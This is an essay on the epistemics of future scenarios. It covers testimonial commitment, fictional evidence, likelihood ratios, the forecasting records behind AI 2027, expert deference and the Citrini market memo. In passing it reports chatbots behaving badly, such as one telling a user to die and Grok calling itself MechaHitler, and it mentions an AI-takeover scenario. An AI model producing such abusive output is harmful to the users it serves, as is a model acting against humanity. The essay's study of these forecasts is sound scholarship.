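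Vesga (2023), in *Communicating Testimonial Commitment*, proposes that to testify is to offer information cooperatively, so what a speaker vouches for depends on what she and her hearer are trying to do together. In his main example, María and Gabriel are planning a barbecue and have everything except charcoal. Gabriel offers to go out for it, and María says, "There is a store down the road." She has vouched that the store is open and sells charcoal, though she said neither. If Gabriel finds it closed, she can excuse herself by saying "I thought it was open", but not by saying "I never said it was open."

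Vesga then changes the case slightly. Jane wants a barbecue, while Sam wants an indoor party, which would need decorations but no charcoal. Jane tells Sam, in the same words María used, that there is a store down the road. She has vouched that it is open, since they need food and drink for either party, but not that it sells charcoal, because they haven't agreed that they need any.

Vesga contrasts both with a police superintendent who remarks, "I gave him a hundred thousand reasons to retire." Listeners may well guess that the superintendent bribed the commissioner, but he can still protest that he never told them so. Vesga concludes that he hasn't testified to the bribe.

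Vesga doesn't discuss scenarios, but his account fits some of them well. Suppose a town council asks engineers to help it decide whether to build a sea wall. The engineers write a story in which a storm floods the high street in 2031 and the mayor gives a speech, and they label it "a scenario, not a prediction". The story would be no use to the council unless the sea could reach the high street, so the engineers have vouched for that, though not for the year or the speech. If a hill turns out to be in the way, they can't excuse themselves by saying it was only a scenario, any more than a speaker can by saying "I never said it was open."

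Now suppose the engineers put the story online. An estate agent reads it to find out what will happen to house prices, and a teenager reads it because she likes disasters. The engineers share no purpose with either reader, except perhaps wanting to be understood. Like Sam, the estate agent can't assume that the engineers checked the points that matter only to him. Wack wrote for a few dozen managers whose decisions he knew about, but a scenario on a public website has thousands of readers with different uses for it, and its authors can't have vouched for everything those readers need.

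### The Terminator as a historical precedent

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky denied that stories are any basis for conclusions about the future. He wrote that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, people asked whether he meant something like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Eighteen years later, he and Nate Soares published their own story about Sable.

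Part of his complaint is about what makes a good story. He quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that you never see a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning. Sudden extinction may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

He also objects that storytellers can't express uncertainty. In his parody, a hero creeps through an alien spacecraft holding a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20%, and a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45%. Nobody could read a whole novel like this, so a novelist has to choose one weapon, even if she has no idea which it would be.

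Yudkowsky's most interesting objection is that people take ideas from fiction without first narrowing down the possibilities. Suppose you are looking for one culprit among about a million people. If each yes-or-no question halves the number of suspects, twenty questions will find him, and the first eighteen will narrow the list to about four people. Somebody who starts by asking "Was it Mr Jones?" has skipped those eighteen questions. Yudkowsky thinks that people who ask whether AIs will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, have done the same, because they picked one possibility out of an enormous number after seeing it in a film.

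He admits that people don't believe the films. Nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* story. But people treat the films as if they were historical cases from some other planet, and say things like "Didn't that lead to nuclear war?" Green and Brock's students made a similar mistake when they took an invented stabbing as a guide to how common stabbings are.

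Some of this doesn't apply to *AI 2027*, which aimed to be accurate and printed ranges beside the story. But the story still follows a single course of events, and readers who discuss it still start from possibilities that somebody else chose.

Yudkowsky also applies the evidential view to fiction, allowing that an author's choices can be evidence. He once argued that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel wasn't a fair test of brain implants, because the man had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised that the character didn't exist, and that he could properly say only that Vinge *chose* to depict him as crippled, for reasons that might or might not have had to do with Vinge's best forecast. He could then give that choice "an appropriate weight of evidence".

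The fact that a scenario makes sense is often only weak evidence that it will happen, because a competent writer can make almost any chain of events seem coherent. The two opposite endings of the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" scenario both follow naturally from the same beginning, and a reader who saw only one might feel that it had to turn out that way. Each added step can also make a story feel better explained, even though it makes the whole story less likely.

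### From 10% to 14%, or to 53%

How much a story should change your mind depends on how likely its author was to write it even if the event weren't coming. Suppose you thought there was a 10% chance that a large bank would fail next year, and then read the economist's story. Out of 1,000 years like this one, 100 would be followed by a failure. She may notice the signs of a coming failure, so say she writes the story in 60% of those years. But she likes writing about bank failures, so say she also writes it in 40% of the other years. Then 60 of her stories would be followed by a failure and 360 would not, so the chance that yours is followed by one is 60 in 420, or about 14%.

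Now suppose she would seldom write such a story unless she saw real danger, so she writes one in only 6% of the years without a failure ahead. She would then raise 54 false alarms and 60 genuine warnings, and your estimate should rise to 60 in 114, or about 53%.

The two cases differ in their *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio is 1.5 in the first case and 10 in the second. Nobody can look up the ratio for a real scenario, but readers can ask what the author would have written if she had thought the outcome unlikely. An honest author wouldn't call a story her best guess if she thought something quite different was more likely, so that label raises the ratio. Planners who have to write a worst case will write one whether or not they expect it, so the ratio is close to 1. The ratio is probably also close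 to 1 when the Centre's scenarios are used as evidence of how common AI misuse will be, because its staff deliberately favoured futures that included misuse.

The ratio can differ between claims in the same story. The economist would be unlikely to describe depositors emptying a bank by phone in a single day if she knew that banks' systems made this impossible. Her story might therefore be good evidence that a run could happen that fast, but poor evidence that one will happen next spring.

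How you came across the scenario also matters. Suppose there are 1,000 experts on a subject, and each has a 5% chance of writing an alarming scenario if the danger is real and a 0.5% chance if it isn't. If you had picked one expert in advance and she wrote one, that would be 10 times as likely if the danger is real. But if you only know that *some* expert has written one, you have learned almost nothing, because even if there is no danger, the chance that at least one of them writes one is over 99%, assuming they decide independently. Readers usually hear about scenarios in the second way, because people send them the ones that are already widely discussed.

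Experts who write scenarios are also not a random sample. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that most people who foresaw recent developments in AI were too busy to write about them, because they were building the technology at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic or trying to make it safe. When his team held a contest for rival scenarios, it received about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality.

People who expect nothing dramatic probably have even less reason to write. A story in which chatbots get slightly better each year until 2035 would be dull, however likely it was. Someone who judged expert opinion by published scenarios would therefore tend to overestimate how many experts expect an upheaval. She could correct for this with surveys, in which researchers ask the same questions of experts who would never write a story.

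### What the authors find out

Writing a scenario can also teach the writer something. Kokotajlo recommends it to anyone who wants to improve their picture of the future. Writing his 2021 story year by year made him consider what chatbots would say about their own feelings when millions of people asked. He guessed that companies would train them to be bland, and that customers would then demand more personality. He told jasmi.news that he wouldn't have thought about any of this otherwise. In an unpublished scenario written at OpenAI, he noticed that companies a few months behind the leader would suddenly have an interest in calling for safety regulation.

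His favourite example is the lie detectors from the *AI 2027* war games. They let two governments question each other's leaders about a treaty, and they also let a president test his own officials for loyalty. In the game many officials failed, and a coup and a countercoup followed.

The coup is no evidence that coups are likely, because the players made it happen. But the team did discover a connection it had overlooked, between a piece of technology and whether two rivals could trust a treaty. Anyone can now think about that connection without taking Kokotajlo's word for it, for example by asking whether a leader would ever agree to the test. In Yudkowsky's terms, the game helped with the early questions, which bring a possibility to people's attention. He thought films spoil this stage by supplying a ready-made answer, but people who have to work out each step themselves may find answers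 that weren't in any film.

The team also learned from an ending it couldn't write. Lifland told AXRP that the team spent a while trying to write a more robust good ending, one that would turn out well even if slowing down for two or three months wasn't enough to make the AI systems safe. Every version seemed unrealistic because it needed geopolitical assumptions they found very hard to make. The slowdown ending they published goes well partly by luck.

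A failure like this can be better evidence than a finished story. Suppose writers produce a convincing story 95% of the time when there is a realistic path to an outcome, and 80% of the time when there isn't, because they are good at writing coherent stories. If you initially put the chance that such a path exists at 50%, their success should raise your estimate only to about 54%, while their failure should lower it to 20%.

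Nobody knows the real figures, and the team may not have thought of the right path. The same group eventually found a good ending with more room for error in *AI 2040: Plan A*, though they gave anything like it at most a 20% chance. Their earlier trouble seems to have been a sign that such endings are unlikely rather than impossible.

Readers of *AI 2027* didn't have this evidence when the scenario came out, because published scenarios don't usually include abandoned drafts. Lifland described the abandoned ending in an interview sixteen months later. Authors could easily add a page about what they tried and failed to write, which might be more useful to a careful reader than another chapter of the story.

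## How far should readers defer to expert scenario writers?

A page about abandoned drafts would mostly help readers who can tell good reasons for abandoning a draft from bad ones. Many readers of *AI 2027* know too little about how companies train AI systems to do that, so they have to decide how far to rely on people who know more.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked what evidence a layperson could use to decide between two experts who disagree, if she can't judge the subject herself. She can watch how well each expert argues and answers the other. She can find out how many other experts agree with each of them, what qualifications they have, and what they stand to gain if people believe them. She can also check how often each has been right before, which Goldman thought might be her best evidence. For example, she can see whether an eclipse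 happens when an astronomer predicted it, even if she can't follow the calculation.

Goldman's two experts disagree about one question, but scenario writers answer hundreds, on subjects from chip production to presidential elections. Asking whether to trust them in general is therefore too broad.

### Who is an expert on what

When *AI 2027* came out, Astral Codex Ten introduced the team by its credentials. OpenAI had hired Kokotajlo for its policy team after his 2021 scenario. Lifland is a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Thomas Larsen used to run the Center for AI Policy, which advises politicians. Romeo Dean helped lead a student AI safety group at Harvard and was becoming an expert in AI hardware.

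These are good reasons to listen to them about AI companies, chips and forecasting in general, but not to defer to them about Chinese espionage, biological weapons or American voters. Kokotajlo more or less conceded the point about voters when he said that nobody his team asked in Washington knew who would win in 2028. Similarly, when a retired general writes about a siege, readers can take her word for how long the ammunition will last, but she knows no more than they do about whether the mayor will resign.

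The team's interests are harder to identify. The AI Futures Project studies dangerous AI, and people pay it more attention when they think the danger is close. Jonas Vollmer, who is on the project's team but isn't one of the scenario's five authors, works for a venture capital firm that invested early in Anthropic, a leading AI company. An investor might want people to think that AI will soon be very powerful. On the other hand, a story in which AI kills nearly everyone would be a strange way to promote an AI company, and the authors published dates under their own names that could embarrass them if wrong. The team's interests are a reason to check the alarming claims with people who don't share those interests, but they aren't evidence that the claims are false.

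### Thirty-five claims from 2021

Readers can now check nearly all of Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) against events. He wrote that he fully expected the world to diverge quickly from his story, and that anyone who held this against him should produce an equally detailed and more accurate scenario from 2021.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by someone outside the scenario writer's team, grades the scenario's first three years. The grader picked out 35 claims and judged 19 right, 9 partly right or unclear, and 7 wrong. (The published totals differ slightly because the grader added up two columns incorrectly.) Accuracy was lower for later years. Seven of the nine claims about 2022 were right, but only seven of the 16 about 2024 were, and another five were wrong.

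The grader spent about an hour on the exercise, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Some of the claims were also easy or vague, such as "The hype is building".

Vague claims can be hard to grade even afterwards. Kokotajlo wrote that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024, and the grader listed this among his most impressive predictions. But when Clara Collier of the magazine *Asterisk* went through the scenario with him a year later, she counted it among the things that hadn't happened, because companies did train some bigger models. She still found the scenario as a whole "frighteningly accurate" (Collier 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*).

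Kokotajlo's correct predictions are mostly about the technology and the business around it. Besides the four listed in the introduction to *AI 2027*, he foresaw that companies would earn back the cost of training a model within a year or so, and that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026.

He did worse on factories and much worse on politics. He expected new chip factories to ease the shortage by 2024, but the shortage got worse. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into four territories, controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. He told Collier that he had basically missed this, though he was very unsure how large the effect of AI propaganda has been. He mentioned "Harris' election" in an aside about 2024 political campaigns, apparently assuming that Kamala Harris would win. The grader likewise had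 the impression that his technical claims were more accurate than his claims about society.

Kokotajlo scored 67% if partly right answers earn half a mark. By the same method, State of AI Report's *Predictions* gives 57% for the 69 predictions that this annual review of the field made from 2018 to 2025. But its writers look only a year ahead, and they deliberately choose unlikely events because they think anyone can score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. So the two percentages don't show who is the better forecaster, and Kokotajlo was right to ask for a rival scenario of the same kind.

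When Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should lead her to trust *AI 2027*, he said "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". *AI 2027* covers fewer years than his 2021 scenario but predicts more technological change, including AI systems taking over AI research. His success in predicting earlier changes is some evidence that he understands the field, but nobody has a record of predicting an event like that takeover.

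Readers also heard about Kokotajlo's 2021 guesses partly because they had turned out well. His later predictions are a fairer test, because people were already paying attention to his forecasts when he made them.

### Two-thirds of the predicted speed

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 part of *AI 2027* themselves. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), they compared how fast each measure had moved with how fast it moved in the story. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the story, the leading companies reach $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI got there in October, after about six months, so on this measure reality was moving at roughly a third of the story's pace.

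The scenario writers concluded that progress overall was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. This figure depends on how they averaged the results. Seven of their 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They averaged by category instead, which gave 58–66%, because they thought computing power was a weaker measure of progress than what AI systems can do. They chose the less flattering method for their headline figure, which makes it easier to trust their grading of their own predictions.

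The accuracy of AI 2027's forecasts varied a lot between measures. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

The worst result was for *uplift*, which measures how much faster AI research goes when researchers have AI tools. After the scenario came out, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a trial in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo decided that their starting estimate had been too high, and that uplift didn't reach the level they had assumed for the start of 2025 until late that year. One of them explained in the comments on a review at Second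 Thoughts that the low score mainly reflected this correction, not slow growth since the start of 2025.

In August 2026 they raised their overall estimate to 70–90%. They have published a spreadsheet of the numerical predictions, so others can redo the calculations.

Outsiders have more reason to check the verdicts that don't involve numbers. The two writers found most of these predictions on track, and noted that one was easy because it was already true when they published. They admitted one clear miss, since the leading company in the story is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the real gap was two months at most. It was harder to grade their prediction that extreme incidents like those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die, would stop. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself MechaHitler. An independent grader might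 have been stricter about this than the two writers, who called it a potential counterexample but pointed to a footnote that excluded behaviour users had prompted, and said it was unclear how far the incident counted.

Some of the story's figures for 2026 can also be checked already. Its leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and Axios reported on 29 September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. If either report is right, actual revenue has already exceeded the story's figure. Valuation is still below the story's figure, since Bloomberg reported on 29 September that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

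A third figure may never be clearly confirmed or refuted. In a typical run of the team's model that matched the story's pace, AI systems could, by the end of 2026, complete coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks, with 80% reliability. METR, whose tests supply the data, said in May that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its current tasks.

Other forecasters made similar mistakes about 2025. Participants in a forecasting survey expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Compared with them, Kokotajlo's team did well on revenue but no better on the benchmark.

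The 2025 chapters mostly extend trends, though. The story's most important claim is that AI systems will speed up their own development so much that they go from automating coding to superintelligence within a year, and even perfectly accurate predictions for 2025 would hardly have tested that claim.

### A curve that reaches infinity

Readers who can't rely on a track record can still use Goldman's first kind of evidence, how experts argue with people who challenge them. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model the team offered to support its dates.

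The model estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One version extends the trend in METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete. The team gave about 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the task length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes about 4.1 and the third about 3.6, and infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months in total. The curve therefore reaches tasks of infinite length in under four years, even if it starts from tasks that take a billionth of a second.

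Titotal thought the team gave little reason to choose this curve over others. He drew six curves that roughly fit at least some of the data, and their predictions for when superhuman coders would arrive ranged from within a year to never. He also found that a graph the team showed the public didn't come from the model, and that a bug made the model imply implausibly slow AI research in the past.

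AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) defends the curve by arguing that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length has no length at which it starts to fail, so its limit is infinite by definition. It concludes that the trend has to speed up at some point to reach that limit in a finite time. The team admitted that they had argued for this badly, but said they now thought the curve deserved more than 45% weight. The argument shows at most that the trend must steepen eventually. It doesn't show that each doubling takes 10% less time or that the steepening has begun, and those are the assumptions that bring the date close.

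They conceded other points. They paid titotal $500 and fixed the bug, which moved the model's median date back by about nine months. They also addressed faults that another critic, Peter Johnson, had found and made a few corrections of their own. Together, these changes moved the median for Lifland's version from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

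Even a layperson who can't follow the equations can see that the team answered its critics in detail, paid them and published how the corrections changed its forecast, which people who only wanted to win an argument probably wouldn't have done. But if a few corrections can move a median by more than two years, readers shouldn't put much weight on the exact year. They also can't assume that someone has already caught a model's mistakes just because the model is public. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal on the forum LessWrong, is by someone who had tried the code before the critique appeared. This person had distrusted the steep curve and switched it off, but missed several of the other problems.

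The model's faults undermine the story's date less than one might think, because the date didn't come from the model. Lifland told AXRP that when work began in early 2024, Kokotajlo had an intuition that AI systems were already very good at most things and mainly needed training on long tasks. The critique doesn't weaken that intuition, but readers who saw the graphs as independent support for it had less support than they thought.

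The two sides also disagreed about what to do with such a weak model. Titotal said people shouldn't base life decisions on models without strong theoretical or empirical support, and should make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answered with the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades. If she ignores AI forecasts because they are speculative, she is in effect forecasting, without giving reasons, that AI won't change legal work much before she has recovered the cost.

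### People who expect it twenty years later

Goldman's layperson would also ask how many other experts agree. Most expect artificial general intelligence later than Kokotajlo and Lifland do. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which it published that June, reports that the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In January, Kokotajlo's median was December 2030 and Lifland's was early 2035.

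Forecasts like these often use different definitions, but the definitions don't seem to explain why Kokotajlo and Lifland expected advanced AI sooner than the panel did. The panel was forecasting an AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Kokotajlo and Lifland were forecasting AI that outperforms the top human experts, which is a higher standard if anything.

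The panel's dates also assume that the event happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. A forecaster who held both views would give the event only a 40% chance of happening by 2050, so her overall median would be later than 2050. The gap between the panel and the team is therefore wider than the gap between their published dates.

Another forecast, made by about 1,900 people on the forecasting website Metaculus in July 2026, falls in between and puts the first general AI system in October 2032. Their definition doesn't match the others either, because it requires the system to be able to assemble a model car as well as pass written tests.

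Agreement among many experts is weaker evidence if they all got their opinion from the same source. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so that a thousand of them add nothing to his word. The people who worry most about AI talk to one another a lot. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* really does disagree with Anthropic, estimating only a 6% chance of powerful AI by that date, but its writer thanks both Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Agreement within this circle is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The same may be true of agreement among doubters who have all read the same sceptics.

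The panel's experts don't have a good recent record either. The Forecasting Research Institute itself says recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Kokotajlo told Collier that "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked", though he agreed that some people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been too optimistic about AGI arriving by now.

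But forecasters can agree about test results and still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone may expect AGI to arrive late because she thinks the tests are a poor guide to it, not because she expects low scores. It cites this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the start-up Mechanize. Better test results don't refute such sceptics, so the Institute's finding counts against only some members of its panel.

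### Deferring completely, or not at all

Linda Zagzebski makes a respectable argument for adopting an expert's view wholesale. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), she held that if you have good reason to think someone is more likely than you to be right, that person's belief should replace your own reasons rather than add to them. If you mix your own guesses with a doctor's diagnosis, you'll usually do worse than the doctor. Kokotajlo has thought about AI for more than a decade, predicted a good deal of its recent history, and lets critics correct him. A reader who has thought about it for an afternoon probably won't improve his estimate by adjusting it to suit her instincts.

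But Zagzebski's argument doesn't tell the reader which expert to choose. The reader could adopt the panel's 2050 by the same reasoning. Jennifer Lackey objects to such wholesale deference because someone who sets aside all her own reasons can no longer notice when an authority says something absurd. Lackey would treat an expert more like an adviser, whose opinion you weigh with everything else you know. That suits scenarios better, especially as scenario writers often say that they don't believe every part.

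The argument for not deferring at all is that the predicted events are very unusual, and extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Kokotajlo told Collier that economists who applied this rule 200 years ago wouldn't have believed anything that has happened since. She answered that at almost any moment in history, it would have been right to predict that you weren't about to live through an industrial revolution, and he didn't dispute it. Both are right. The rule is a good starting point, but someone who gives the experts no weight will be right in most decades and wrong in the one that matters most.

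A reader can't avoid deferring to somebody. If she ignores Kokotajlo because most economists expect nothing as dramatic as his scenario, she is deferring to the economists instead. She is choosing between sources with different records on different questions.

Disagreement between forecasters won't always affect what a reader should do. Suppose Lifland's law student would give up her place only if she thought AI was at least 60% likely to take over legal work before she graduates in 2029. Kokotajlo's January forecast for AI outdoing top experts by then was under 50%, and Lifland's and the panel's were lower still, so the student can go to law school without deciding whom to believe.

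### One claim at a time

A reader can break a scenario into claims and ask three questions about each. Did the writer vouch for the claim, or include it only to fill out the story? Has the writer, or anyone else, shown that they can predict this kind of thing? Do people with an equally good record, who didn't get their view from the writer, disagree? The reader should defer more when the writer vouched for the claim and has a good record on that subject, and less when equally good judges disagree. If nobody has a good record, the reader has to go by the arguments, and a reader who can't judge those either should give a wide range of estimates.

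The story summary in Scott Alexander's launch post shows how much the answer to this question can vary. In 2027, AI coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially. This takes AI past human level in the middle of the year and to superintelligence by early 2028. Meanwhile, the US government starts to bring the AI companies under its influence, and China steals the leading American system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

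The first claim is about the subject Kokotajlo and Lifland know best. They vouched for it, and they have a decent record of predicting what AI systems will do next. But they now expect it to happen later than it does in the story, so a reader who trusts them should adopt their current view. Kokotajlo told the Senate in September that he saw a 50% chance of companies automating the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. Lifland has generally expected things later than Kokotajlo, and outside experts later still, so the reader might settle on a probability well below 50%, though still far too high to ignore.

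Readers have less reason to defer on the jump to superintelligence within a year, because nobody has a record of predicting anything like it. Kokotajlo thinks the step from automated coding to superintelligence would take about a year, Lifland thinks about two, and many experts doubt it would be nearly that fast. Their skill at predicting earlier trends doesn't carry over, so the reader needs to know why AI research would speed up so much. One objection she can follow without technical training is that automated researchers would have to share the computing power they need for experiments. The team says it has allowed for this, but if she can't tell whether it has allowed enough, she shouldn't share the team's confidence.

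The team vouched for the broad claim that the government would get involved, but its members have no special record of predicting politics, and the 2021 scenario did badly on that subject. Someone who has worked on defence contracts would be a better guide to how Washington treats companies it depends on.

Security specialists can judge whether AI companies protect their weights well enough to stop a determined state from stealing them, and a reader can ask the specialists without having any view about AI's future. The claim that China would order the theft in a particular month is a guess, and the date is included because the story needs one. A civil servant who reads the passage could therefore start improving the companies' security on the specialists' advice, even if she thinks superintelligence is decades away.

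## Who answers for the effects of a scenario that said it was not a prediction?

A reader who judges a scenario one claim at a time can still lose money because of how other readers react to it. On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research published its memo about an economic crisis and said at the top that it wasn't predicting one. The next day, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 821.9 points, or 1.7%. If the memo helped cause the fall, some of the people who lost money had never seen it or its disclaimer.

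### A memo dated June 2028

Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, wrote the memo *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citrini 2026) with Alap Shah. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* describes Shah as an AI entrepreneur and investor. In the preface, they call the memo "a scenario, not a prediction" and deny that it is "AI doomer fan-fiction". They hoped to leave readers better prepared for "left tail risks", an investor's phrase for unlikely but very bad outcomes. Below the preface, they crossed out the real date and wrote 30 June 2028.

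In the story, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of American shares, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. Companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies with shrinking profits buy more AI to cut costs further. Then software companies that investors bought with borrowed money default, and lenders begin to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market because well-paid borrowers are losing their jobs.

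Kokotajlo's team invented the company OpenBrain, but Citrini used real names throughout. In an invented headline credited to Bloomberg and dated October 2026, shares in the software company ServiceNow fall 18%. In another, credited to the *Financial Times*, the customer-service company Zendesk breaks the terms of its loans. Citrini also made up a remark by Kevin Warsh as chair of the Federal Reserve. It mixed these inventions with real events, such as investors' $10.2 billion purchase of Zendesk in 2022.

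### How much of the fall was due to the memo

Investors had other reasons to sell that Monday. According to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*, Donald Trump was introducing new trade tariffs to replace ones that had recently been struck down. The same day, the AI company Anthropic announced a tool for working with COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use. IBM, which sells machines and services that go with COBOL, fell 13.2%, its worst day since 2000. The Dow has thirty companies and gives more weight to those with high share prices, such as IBM, so IBM alone probably accounted for a good part of the index's 821.9-point fall. The S&P 500 fell by only 1%.

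The effect is easier to see in the companies that the memo named. Shares in Visa, Mastercard, and delivery and ride-hailing firms all fell, as did those of private investment firms that lend to software companies. Linas's *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* reports that one of these lenders, KKR, lost 9%. But investors had been worrying about AI and software for weeks, which makes the memo's effect hard to isolate. A better test would compare the named companies with similar ones that Citrini left out, but the news reports didn't include this comparison. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested only that the dip may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

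The authors seem to have been surprised. In *How Dangerous Is This Market*, Greenberg quotes Shah telling Bloomberg that he had expected a small reaction. According to Oninvest, Van Geelen said he wouldn't have made the memo free if he had known how shares would react. He thought it had set off investors who were already anxious. By April the firm was joking that its hypothetical scenarios had brought it death threats. Authors aren't responsible for people who threaten to kill them, whatever they owe their readers.

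### An April Fool about the water

Someone who blames Citrini for that Monday could mean several things. Suppose a local newspaper reports on 1 April that the town's water turns people's teeth blue, and prints "April Fool" in small type at the foot of the page. Nobody can fairly call the editor a liar or ask her how she knows. But a man with poor eyesight misses the small type, stops drinking tap water and makes himself ill. The editor didn't lie to him, but she should have foreseen that somebody would miss it, and she could easily have used larger type.

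Suppose everyone in town gets the joke, but many expect their neighbours to fall for it. They hurry to buy bottled water before it runs out, and by noon it is gone. Nobody misread anything, and larger type wouldn't have helped, but what the editor printed still caused the shortage.

An author may have to answer for whether her claims are true, for misreadings she could have foreseen, and for what her text causes. A disclaimer mainly changes her responsibility for the truth of her claims. It reduces misreadings only if readers notice it and take it into account, and experiments on fiction labels give some reason to doubt that they do. It hardly matters for effects that don't depend on anyone misreading her.

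### What Citrini still had to defend

Because Citrini said its scenario was not a prediction, the firm will have no failed forecast to withdraw if unemployment in June 2028 is 5%. The disclaimer doesn't protect the scenario's reasoning from criticism, though, because preparing for a crisis makes sense only if it could happen.

Critics challenged the scenario's reasoning. Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, summarises for *Fortune*. Flight mocked the idea that anyone could learn the future of the job market from "a hypothetical scenario posted on Substack". He argued that if AI took over office work as fast as in the story, demand for computing power would push up its price until employing people was cheaper for some tasks. The savings from AI would also lower prices,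 so people could buy more, and add to profits, which companies would invest, pay out or be taxed on. Flight thought that total spending could collapse only if wages did and almost nobody spent the profits.

Flight also pointed out that advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year before. Citrini had written that the first wave of layoffs "began in early 2026", when it published the memo. Flight was therefore checking a statement about the present, though the figure would have been irrelevant if the story had been set entirely in 2028.

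The economist Paul Krugman raised an objection about spending similar to Flight's. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, he allows that AI could cause a recession in one case, where the people and firms that lose from it are deep in debt and have to cut their spending sharply, but he sees no evidence of that. Citrini had spent much of the memo arguing that private loans and mortgages were this kind of weak point, so Krugman and the firm disagree about how large and how fragile those debts are. Citrini can't avoid that argument by saying the memo was only a scenario.

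A milder version of the story has some historical precedent. Lichtenberg mentions the "Engels' pause", a period around the start of the 19th century when output per person in Britain rose while wages stagnated. Robert Armstrong of the *Financial Times*, otherwise one of the critics, reported the comparison in his column.

### Martians and traders

Krugman compares the memo with Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which CBS broadcast on 30 October 1938 as if reporters were covering a Martian invasion. The programme included occasional notices that it was a drama. By Krugman's account, thousands of Americans still panicked, because the Depression and the approach of war had left them ready to believe bad news. He thinks that tariffs and the danger of a war with Iran had done the same to investors in 2026. (Some historians, including A. Brad Schwartz, think newspapers greatly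 exaggerated the panic of 1938.)

The comparison fits the mood better than the mistake readers made. A listener who tuned in late could believe that Martians had landed in New Jersey, but few traders can have believed that it was June 2028. They were more likely to think that Citrini expected the crisis, and some professional readers did write as if it did. Lichtenberg calls the memo "highly speculative" fiction, but a few paragraphs later describes the firm as predicting "a bloodbath in private credit". Van Geelen and Shah could have foreseen this kind of misreading. They could also have foreseen that invented headlines naming real companies and credited to Bloomberg would circulate without the preface, though each headline does carry its future date.

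But the market could have fallen even if investors understood that nobody had predicted a crash. Suppose a crash would cut share prices by a third. If the memo persuades investors that a crash is three percentage points more likely than they had thought, shares should fall by about 1%. Other investors may think the memo is nonsense but sell anyway because they expect people who believe it to sell.

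It would be harsh to hold Citrini responsible for all of this. Investors are supposed to make up their own minds, and if analysts had to pay for the losses that followed every persuasive argument, nobody would publish unwelcome ones. The firm is easier to blame for naming real companies. An author who wants to show how a software company might collapse can invent the company without weakening the argument much, as Kokotajlo's team did. Citrini presumably named real ones to make the story more vivid to investors, and the investors it reached owned shares in those companies.

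### When "I never claimed that" works

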